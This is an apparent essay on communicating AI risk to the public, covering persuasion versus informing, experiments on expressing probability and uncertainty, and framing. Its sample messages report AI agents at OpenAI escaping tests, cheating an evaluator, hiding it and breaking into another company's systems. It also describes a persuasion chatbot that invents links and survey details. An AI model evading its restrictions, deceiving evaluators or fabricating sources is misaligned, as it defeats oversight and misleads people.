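Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes a larger project of preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to accept the vaccine.

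Transparent messages don't always earn more trust from sceptics either. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people who chose the message format they found most trustworthy. A fully transparent format got 28.3% of the choices and a nontransparent one got 29.0%. Based on Kerr and colleagues' results, we would expect this group in particular to prefer transparency. Choosing between formats is a different task from rating a single message, which may explain part of the conflict.

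On this evidence, a communicator who admits doubts probably won't lose much trust but may lose some influence. None of these results shows whether readers' beliefs became more accurate, because people can also trust a misleading message.

### What counterarguments did to estimates of AI risk

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, also polled the American public. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave a new estimate.

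The arguments came from a list the group also published as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. In this argument, the systems will be competent enough to gain power, so AI will largely control the future and direct it against human interests. Counterarguments follow, the first being that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

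In the first poll, participants saw the counterarguments too. Seven people raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. If the 28 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%, presumably percentage points. This is weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

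AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy", and some of the results support that description. Some participants read a control argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked as the third most compelling of eleven arguments, but third from last at raising estimates. Participants changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut an estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts also tested the versions with and without counterarguments in separate polls, so the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways.

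The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. The argument was that experts give substantial credence to human extinction, "e.g. 5%". But participants in the polls had started with a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so one reader suggested that they had moved towards the experts' number. If so, the argument failed to persuade people of a higher risk because it informed them of what researchers believed, which for most of them meant a lower estimate.

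The same reader found it embarrassing for humanity that counterarguments could reverse an argument's effect, and proposed adding a reply to each one, but admitted that this might reverse the effect again. If people are mostly persuaded by the last argument they read, a writer can include every argument from both sides and still push readers in either direction by choosing the order. Writers who want a balanced message should therefore test it in both orders.

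### The case for advocacy

The first poll gives someone who wants to warn the public a reason to leave out counterarguments. But advocates also have arguments that don't depend on one small poll.

Suppose a law on safety tests would do 1 unit of harm to society and prevent an AI catastrophe that would do 1,000. The law is worth passing if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. The evidence warrants 1%, but a voter's credence is 0.01%. A careful article would raise it to 0.05%, leaving her opposed to the law, while a frightening film would raise it to 30% and win her support. The film would leave her belief 29 percentage points from the warranted figure instead of about one, but she would vote the right way. An advocate can therefore admit that the film distorts her belief and still defend it on the grounds that preventing the catastrophe matters more than the accuracy of her belief.

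Time may also be short. Building the partnerships that Fischhoff recommends could take years. If Marcus Williams is right that extinction could come within three years, a patient and scrupulous debate could end too late to affect anything.

AI companies will keep using advertising to persuade the public even if their critics start adding caveats. People who hear confident reassurances and hesitant warnings may conclude that the reassurances rest on better evidence.

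Advocates also argue that neutral language understates a real danger, because a calm tone can suggest that nothing is urgent. Fischhoff notes that people who are used to confident experts may mistake an open admission of uncertainty for evasion, or conclude that one scientist's guess is as good as another's. He thought this sometimes happened with climate change, when people took the debate to mean that "anything goes" even though the probabilities given by the most and least worried scientists overlapped considerably.

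The problem could be worse with AI if, as Field suggests, some experts are calm because they don't know the arguments. A reporter who gives both camps equal space would then treat a lack of knowledge as a considered opinion.

Some writers on AI safety have openly chosen to persuade. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tests which themes could best mobilise the public, rather than which dangers are most likely or most severe. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, presents a chatbot that tries to convince people that AI threatens humanity. ("X-risk" means existential risk, and "pilling" is slang for converting someone to a view.) Its defender, responding to the charge that it was a "lying propaganda bot", admitted that it invents links and some survey details, but said that it does not deliberately make up facts to suit its case and is very good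 at "valid and rigorous arguments".

### The replies

The voter who saw the film will vote on other laws too. The next proposal might be a ban on AI research that would also prevent the catastrophe but would cost 100 units. At the warranted probability of 1%, the ban's expected benefit is 10 units, so she should oppose it. But she believes the probability is 30%, so she thinks the benefit is 300 units and supports it. So the exaggeration that led her to vote correctly the first time now leads her to make a mistake. The film-maker could avoid this only by controlling every later decision that depends on her belief, or by correcting the belief after the first vote, which would mean admitting that the film had exaggerated.

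The argument from high stakes also depends on the advocate being right about the danger. Someone who believes AI will soon cure cancer could use it to justify an equally misleading film about the millions who will die if governments slow AI down.

If the advocate turns out to be wrong, people who received only a conclusion have no good way to correct it. Someone who has simply come to fear AI doesn't know which news should reassure her, whereas someone who supports a law because AI agents have broken out of tests knows that the case would be weaker if, for example, nothing escaped in several years of tests. Advocates can also lose the chance to discover their own mistakes. Fischhoff points out that lay people sometimes know things experts don't, such as how people like themselves would behave in an evacuation, but experts learn this only if they ask.

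Lost trust can be just as hard to repair, and Fischhoff warns that the damage can be irreversible. Egger says in *No attempts at persuasion, just plain honest information* that researchers lose trust when they seem to be pursuing a mission of their own. Critics quoted by Scientific American discounted AI Impacts' survey of researchers because of the group's links to effective altruism, a movement that has made existential risk one of its causes. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that such criticism is "probably hard to head off" and pointed out that she had written at length about the counterarguments. So a group can lose trust through its associations even when it publishes both sides, and publishing only one side gives critics a better reason to distrust it.

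Opponents can also copy the method. A commenter on the post about the chatbot asked whether its success depended on being right, or whether someone could use the same approach to spread false beliefs. The chatbot experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that they could. This objection is weaker for ordinary advertising, because AI companies already know how to advertise and will keep doing it whether or not their critics do. But critics who leave out inconvenient evidence are in a poor position to demand that companies publish theirs.

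Most of these replies are objections to selecting or exaggerating evidence, and an advocate can recommend a policy without doing either. Kerr and colleagues note that a writer could include everything the five rules require and then openly recommend one option, though they did not test such a message. This message would break the first rule but follow the other four. A campaign group could reasonably write this way, since everyone knows it wants something. A government agency or scientific panel that has promised to inform people should leave the recommendation out.

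### One message, written twice

Two messages of exactly 100 words show what the choice changes. Both describe the events of 2026 at OpenAI and use the 2024 AI Impacts survey. This one aims to persuade:

> This summer, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their tests. They got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into another company's computers. No person directed the steps. The agents' makers are already planning stronger ones. In a survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more. You would not board a plane with those odds. No one can promise that the next agents will stop when we tell them to. We are asking you to call your representative today and demand a pause.

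This one aims to inform:

> In 2026, AI agents in training and tests at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and broke into another company's systems. No person directed the individual steps, but people stopped the agents. Experts disagree about whether stronger systems could permanently escape human control. In one survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Only a tenth of those invited answered, and nobody can check such estimates. A pause in AI development would leave more time for safety research but delay useful products.

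The first message is factually accurate but misleads, mainly by omission. Its readers don't learn that people stopped the agents, and they may conclude that nobody could. They learn that half the researchers gave at least 10%, but not that the other half gave less, or that nine in ten of those invited didn't answer. The plane analogy is the kind of risk comparison that Fischhoff criticises. Passengers can take another flight, and the comparison hides the question of what downsides a pause would have.

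An AI company could use the same facts to reassure people. It could write that staff stopped the agents, that nearly half of the researchers put the chance of disaster below 10%, that most of those invited did not reply, and that a pause would delay useful products. A reader who saw only that message would be as badly informed as one who saw only the first.

The second message breaks none of the five rules outright. It addresses two likely misconceptions, that an AI system can take only steps its programmers wrote and that nobody can stop an agent once it has escaped. But its author still made choices that affect what readers will think. The message opens with the break-in, which makes the danger vivid before any doubts appear. It presents a pause as the only possible response, and readers who dislike pauses may decide that the danger must be small. If the author had mentioned outside safety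 tests instead, responding to the risk would have seemed much less burdensome.

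## Stating probabilities, uncertainty and expert disagreement

The informative message about OpenAI's agents included a range of expert estimates, the small number of researchers who had replied, and an acknowledgement that nobody could check the figures. It could instead have used the word "unlikely" for extinction, given only the median, or quoted one worried expert and one calm one. Psychologists have tested most of these options, mainly on climate change, medicine and economic statistics, and found that readers can draw quite different conclusions from the same evidence.

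### Words or numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, assigns fixed probability ranges to seven phrases. For example, "very likely" means above 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" means below 1%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the phrases as intended. Its 223 volunteers, from a university community, read sentences from an IPCC report and gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the report's authors could have meant. Some volunteers could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The last two columns below show how many gave a range wholly within the official one.

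| Phrase | Official meaning | Readers without the table | Readers with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This test is strict, because someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would fail it. But readers' best guesses were also often outside the official ranges, erring towards 50%. Most readers also put some of the phrases in the wrong order.

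A later study of almost 11,000 people found the same pull towards 50% in all 25 samples (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). On average, people took "very unlikely" to mean 41% (Mother Jones, 2014, *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming*). If people read articles about AI the same way, a scientist who calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 3% may frighten readers she wanted to calm.

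Experts also disagree about what probability words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This is possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to them. Similarly, one AI researcher might call a 10% chance of extinction "likely" and another "unlikely".

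Phrases with similar numerical meanings can also make readers think about different outcomes. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked British adults about "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility". In their first experiment, people took these to mean about 19% and 15%. Yet 91% explained "unlikely" with a reason why the event would not happen, while only 21% did so for "a small possibility". People were also more likely to think that a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues. The researchers recommend positive phrases such as "a small possibility" because they make scientists seem more united, but that is a poor reason to use them for extinction from AI, on which experts are divided.

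The simplest remedy is to print the number beside the word every time, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". In the large study, this raised the share of readings that matched the IPCC's definitions from 27% to 40%, so most still missed the official range, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. AI risk has no official vocabulary to preserve, so a communicator can leave out the word and give only the number. The IPCC's scale would also be too coarse for AI risk, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 0.9% and one in a billion.

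### Natural frequencies

Percentages are especially hard to interpret when one probability depends on another. Suppose a company's monitor looks for AI agents that try to get round their restrictions. Agents attempt this in 1% of runs. The monitor flags 90% of the runs with an attempt and 5% of the runs without one. How likely is it that a flagged run contains an attempt?

Natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts of cases from a single group, make it easier to see how likely a flagged run is to contain a real escape attempt. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain an attempt, and a monitor flags 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 59 flagged runs, or about 15%, contain a real attempt, though readers who know that the monitor catches 90% of attempts may answer 90%. A headline reporting that the monitor caught 59 escape attempts would exaggerate the number it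 caught more than sixfold.

A meta-analysis cited in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when given probabilities and 24% did when given natural frequencies. Training helps much more. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could work out what a positive mammogram implied before they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, and 87% could afterwards. But about three-quarters of people in the meta-analysis failed even with natural frequencies, and Weber and colleagues found that many people turn the counts back into probabilities before calculating. Public messages should therefore give the result of the calculation as a count, such as "9 of the 59".

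A 5% chance that AI destroys the world can't be stated as a natural frequency, because there is no set of worlds to count. A writer can still count the people who gave an estimate: "Of every 100 researchers who answered, 51 said 10% or more." Two small probabilities are easier to compare when they have the same denominator. The 2022 tournament's medians of 3% and 0.38% become 30 in 1,000 and about 4 in 1,000. If they are written as "1 in 33" and "1 in 263", the smaller risk has the larger number. Odds also need care, because the graduates' answers in odds differed enormously from their answers in percentages.

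### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

People who give estimates prefer words partly because numbers can look more precise than they are. A range avoids false precision, but it also makes the estimator's doubt explicit.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, on how admitting uncertainty affects trust. In one text, an official report put the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom at 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that figure. Others also saw either a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average effects across all four experiments, compared with stating no uncertainty. Effects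 are measured in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

| What readers judged | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means that about 71% of the control group trusted the number more than the average reader of the verbal statement did. For the numerical range, the figure is about 56%, where 50% would mean no effect.

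Readers who learn that a figure is uncertain should trust it somewhat less, but they can't tell from the verbal statement how uncertain the figure is. The range in the unemployment example was only about 5% either way, and readers of the verbal statement may have imagined a much wider one. The experiments therefore compare a precise statement of uncertainty with a vague one, as well as numbers with words.

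The team also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. Readers who saw only the word "estimated" or "around" before a figure noticed no more uncertainty than readers who saw the figure alone.

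People may accept uncertainty more readily in forecasts, including those about AI, than in claims about the present. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment with 2,309 British adults on COVID-19 deaths. Some participants read that modellers expected 591 deaths a day in the coming week, either with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or the modellers, but a vague caveat reduced trust in the number by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

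Van der Bles and colleagues also found that a range with no central figure reduced trust in the number, while the same range with a central figure did not, so it is better to give the median of AI risk estimates as well as the spread. Halving or doubling the width of a range did not change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may therefore not realise that "1% to 25%" is a very wide range unless the writer tells them.

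None of these experiments used a range produced by disagreement among experts. A statistical range shows how far off an estimate might be, but the range of 1% to 25% in the 2024 AI Impacts survey shows where the middle half of researchers' answers fell. The other half were at the ends of that range or beyond them. Readers who see the range without this explanation may think that scientists have ruled out everything outside it.

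### An uncertain outcome and weak evidence

An AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction could change a great deal with new evidence. A fair twenty-sided die also has a 5% chance of landing on 20, but that figure is based on excellent evidence and would hardly change after another hundred rolls.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles et al., 2019) distinguishes "direct" uncertainty, which is doubt about a fact or number, from "indirect" uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the evidence behind it. One of its examples is the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. Intelligence officials had warned about the limits of their evidence, but the published version did not make those warnings clear enough, which an official inquiry later called a serious weakness.

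Readers tend to assume that the evidence is good unless told otherwise. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (2021), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic on how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People who saw no label for the quality of the evidence responded much like those who read that it was "high". Those who read that it was "low" trusted the information about a quarter of a standard deviation less and thought eye protection less effective. So readers who see "10%" with no comment on the evidence will probably treat it as a well-established figure.

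The IPCC uses a "likelihood" scale for the probability of an outcome and a separate "confidence" scale for the quality of the evidence and the agreement among scientists. The public could easily confuse the two, since "low confidence in a 10% risk of extinction" sounds like a low risk. A plainer version would be "The median estimate is 10%, but the evidence is weak, so the real risk could be much higher or lower."

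### Reporting divided experts

Journalists often deal with disagreement by quoting one expert on each side. This creates false balance when nearly all experts are on one side. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested how this affects readers in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). Everyone in his experiments saw a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. These readers perceived less agreement overall, and they distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one.

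Whether it is fair to give two sides of an AI debate equal space depends on the question. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey divided almost evenly on whether the chance of extinction or a similar disaster is at least 10%, so quoting one from each side of that line represents them well. A debate between someone who says zero and someone who says 99% would misrepresent them, because most respondents were far from both. Koehler's results suggest that printing the survey figures below the debate wouldn't fully correct the impression. Quoting people near the 25th and 75th percentiles, or adding someone from the middle, would be better.

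Where experts do agree, a communicator can say so. The best-known example is the statement that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this message on 10,527 people. The message corrected their estimates of the scientific consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. Its effects on their own beliefs about climate change were about 0.1 standard deviations or less, and it did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis made no difference. These results suggest that a consensus message teaches people what experts think but changes little else, which is acceptable if the communicator's aim is to inform.

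No single probability of extinction from AI could support such a message, because any figure would misrepresent most of the researchers. "The risk deserves attention" is a better candidate, since people with very different credences can agree on it. A researcher who puts the probability at 1% and another who puts it at 25% may both want more work on preventing a disaster that would kill billions. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 70% of respondents thought AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did.

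The 70% figure is well short of 97%, and it comes from the minority of researchers who answered the survey. Researchers also have no special authority over priorities, which depend on values, and some would benefit from more research funding. An honest version would therefore report that "about 70% of the AI researchers who answered wanted more priority for safety research", not that "science says we must act". It should also give the spread of probabilities researchers assigned to a catastrophe, or readers may infer that the 70% all expect one.

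### A vote share reported as a probability

Even careful researchers can misinterpret a number. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which included three scenarios for AI in 2030. An announcement said the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prizewinning novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks.

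Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the panel's 23% was a predicted share of votes, not the probability of a scenario. The Institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress. Bouchard compares this to forecasting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

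Two experts can give the same forecast of how many panellists will choose the rapid scenario, yet disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 75% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, so her average forecast is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 10 = 23%. Ben is sure that progress will be moderate, so he gives rapid progress practically no chance. He also forecasts 23%, because he is sure that 23% of panellists will call moderate progress rapid.

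Panellists were asked about the "best matching" scenario and could not choose "none of these". Even the slow scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, yet it would still have been the closest match if AI had stopped improving in 2025. The 28% for that scenario was therefore not the chance that everything in it would happen.

One of the report's authors defended the question on the grounds that researchers can score the answers in 2030, even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. That is a good reason to ask the question, but not to report the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. By 2 December the Institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is clumsier but accurate. Journalists could catch such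 errors by reading the original question before they describe the answers.

### Dated predictions and false alarms

If a warning gives a date and the predicted event hasn't happened by then, the public may ignore the next warning. The evidence for this is mixed, and most of it comes from weather warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than expected in areas of the United States where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents did not know the ratio and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Deaths are a more serious measure than self-reported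 behaviour, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect deaths.

In LeClerc and Joslyn's laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants received advice each night on whether to treat a town's roads against ice, then decided for themselves. They followed the advice less often, and made worse decisions, when it had produced many false alarms. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved their decisions. This suggests that stating probabilities helps, though participants got feedback after every decision, and the public gets very little feedback on AI.

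When a warning includes a probability, listeners can also work out how much a period without disaster should count against it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of an AI catastrophe within three years and another gives 2%. If three years pass without one, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 30% chance and the second 98%. The likelihood ratio is about 3.3 in favour of the second, so listeners should trust the first noticeably less. A forecaster who had said 5% would lose almost no credibility, because calibrated 5% warnings are followed by no disaster nineteen times out of twenty.

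If a 70% forecast applied only to a world without AI regulation, and governments then regulated AI, the forecast remains untested. The forecaster has to state that condition beforehand, or bringing it up later will look like an excuse. And because nobody would survive an extinction, every extinction warning whose date has passed will look like a false alarm, even if the risk was high.

Reassurances can fail in the same way. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025. Anyone who reported that as "AI won't manage it by 2025" would have been plainly wrong, while the forecasters could at least say they had left a small chance.

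### Rewriting one claim

People debating AI often say things like "Experts say there is a 5% chance AI kills everyone." The 5% matches the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so the easiest correction is to update it to 10%, the median in the 2024 survey.

| Detail | What the sentence suggests | What the 2024 survey supports |
|---|---|---|
| Who was asked | Experts in general | AI researchers, of whom a tenth replied |
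| The event | Everybody dies | Extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power |
| The spread | Experts agree on one figure | A quarter said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more |
| The conditions | None | No deadline, and nothing about how governments respond |
| The evidence | Somebody has measured the risk | Personal judgements, with no past cases to check them against |

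A full version could read:

In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, but a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. The question set no deadline and did not say whether governments would act to reduce the risk. Only a tenth of those contacted replied. The answers are personal judgements, with no past cases to check them against.

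That is far too long for a headline, and people who share it will shorten it, so the writer should decide what the short version keeps. "AI researchers split on extinction risk, from 1% or less to 25% or more" is about as long as the original claim, but nobody can quote it as a single agreed number. It leaves out the response rate, the exact event and the conditions, which the article has to supply.

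## Choosing frames, emotions and examples

A message's frame is the aspect of an issue it puts first, such as jobs, children or extinction. A frame can change how large a risk seems without adding any evidence about it, and so can a frightening tone or a memorable example. If a newspaper prints the same range of researchers' estimates beneath a photograph of a ruined city or beneath one of an engineer at her desk, readers may come away with very different ideas of the danger. Communicators can't avoid framing, because every message has to put something first.

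### Why some dangers feel larger than others

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Two groups of qualities accounted for most of the differences between hazards. The first, which Slovic called "dread", is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair to those who bear the risk. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists and slow to cause harm.

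The more the public dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely. In one comparison of thirty activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

An AI system that escapes human control would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Scam emails written by chatbots score low on dread, although criminals already send them. A writer can also raise or lower the same system's scores on both scales by calling it "an alien mind that nobody understands" or "software that sometimes ignores instructions".

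Dread is partly reasonable. Slovic argued that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns, such as whether people chose to take the risk. These concerns are good reasons to care more about a danger or want stricter laws, but they don't make the harm more likely. If a message increases dread and its readers then raise their probability estimates, they have treated a reason for concern as evidence of likelihood.

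Vivid cases affect estimates of frequency more directly. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, people thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did. Diseases killed about fifteen times as many, but accidents get more news coverage.

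*From Catastrophic to Concrete* discusses the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose death led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. It acknowledges that such a case can make people overestimate how common these deaths are. Yet it recommends telling stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", because they make the public care about AI policy. A campaign that follows this advice should at least state how often the harm occurs, or say that nobody knows.

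An example can increase concern even if it never happened. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about AI harms such as deepfakes and biased facial recognition. All the stories increased concern, and those about one identifiable victim increased it more than those that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others drew on news reports.

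### Fear and the possibility of doing something

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's attitudes or behaviour by frightening them. The best-known account of how such messages work is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they judge what Witte calls efficacy, which is whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who feel threatened but capable try to reduce the danger, while those who feel helpless try to reduce their fear instead, for example by deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

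Extinction warnings seem especially likely to leave people feeling helpless. A smoker can stop smoking, but a reader who learns that AI might kill everyone can do little beyond voting, donating or writing to a politician. If Witte is right, a terrifying article that offers no remedy could even lead some readers to put the risk lower than the evidence supports.

The main meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (2015) by Melanie Tannenbaum, Justin Hepler and colleagues, found no such backfire. It combined 248 samples with 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which would put the average recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included efficacy information, meaning it said what people could do, and still 0.21 when it did not. But *Threatening Communication* (2013), by Gjalt-Jorn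 Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, used only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, and it found that threats worked only when efficacy was high.

Most of this research concerns health risks that doctors understand well. A fear appeal that gets people to stop smoking has probably made their beliefs about smoking more accurate, so researchers had little reason to check whether it did. Experts disagree about the size of the risk of AI catastrophe, so an equally persuasive fear appeal about AI could make people's beliefs more accurate or less.

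A master's student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups to test fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk. Three groups each read a different version of an article saying that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused only on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of these.

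The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest rating on a 7-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency, and the differences between them were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work, which fits the research on efficacy.

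The student warned that the study was "highly imperfect" and tested too many things at once. It used one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles could also explain the results. One important difference for calibration is that the hopeful article described efforts to make AI safer, which gave readers a reason to lower their estimate of the danger. They may therefore have been responding to evidence as well as tone.

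### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the extinction frame even if the danger is real, because they think it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* pointed out that superintelligence is easy to talk about because books tell wonderful stories about it, but that this doesn't mean it is "where the greatest risk lies".

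*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants saw five news headlines with short opening texts about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

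Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms and, if anything, increased AI's perceived capability to cause them.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third and largest experiment, people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

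This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people stop worrying about bias or job losses. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. But many critics worry that newspapers, research funders and legislatures will be distracted. Unlike a participant, who can rate two dangers highly, a legislature can't spend the same week on two bills. Addressing this worry would require evidence on how these institutions divide their time and money.

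### Jobs, children and electricity

Campaigners who want people to act, not just worry, have looked for frames that work better than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

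People who prefer one message to another won't necessarily sign a petition. In the project's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, often thinking it was up to them to retrain, so the winning theme might not produce much action. The ranking also depends on a handful of sentences. One message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

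One of the paper's explanations for the poor result of existential risk is that people avoid reminders of death. This is hard to reconcile with its observation that stories about suicides drew extraordinary public interest. Another of its explanations, that an AI takeover is unlike anything people have experienced, is more convincing.

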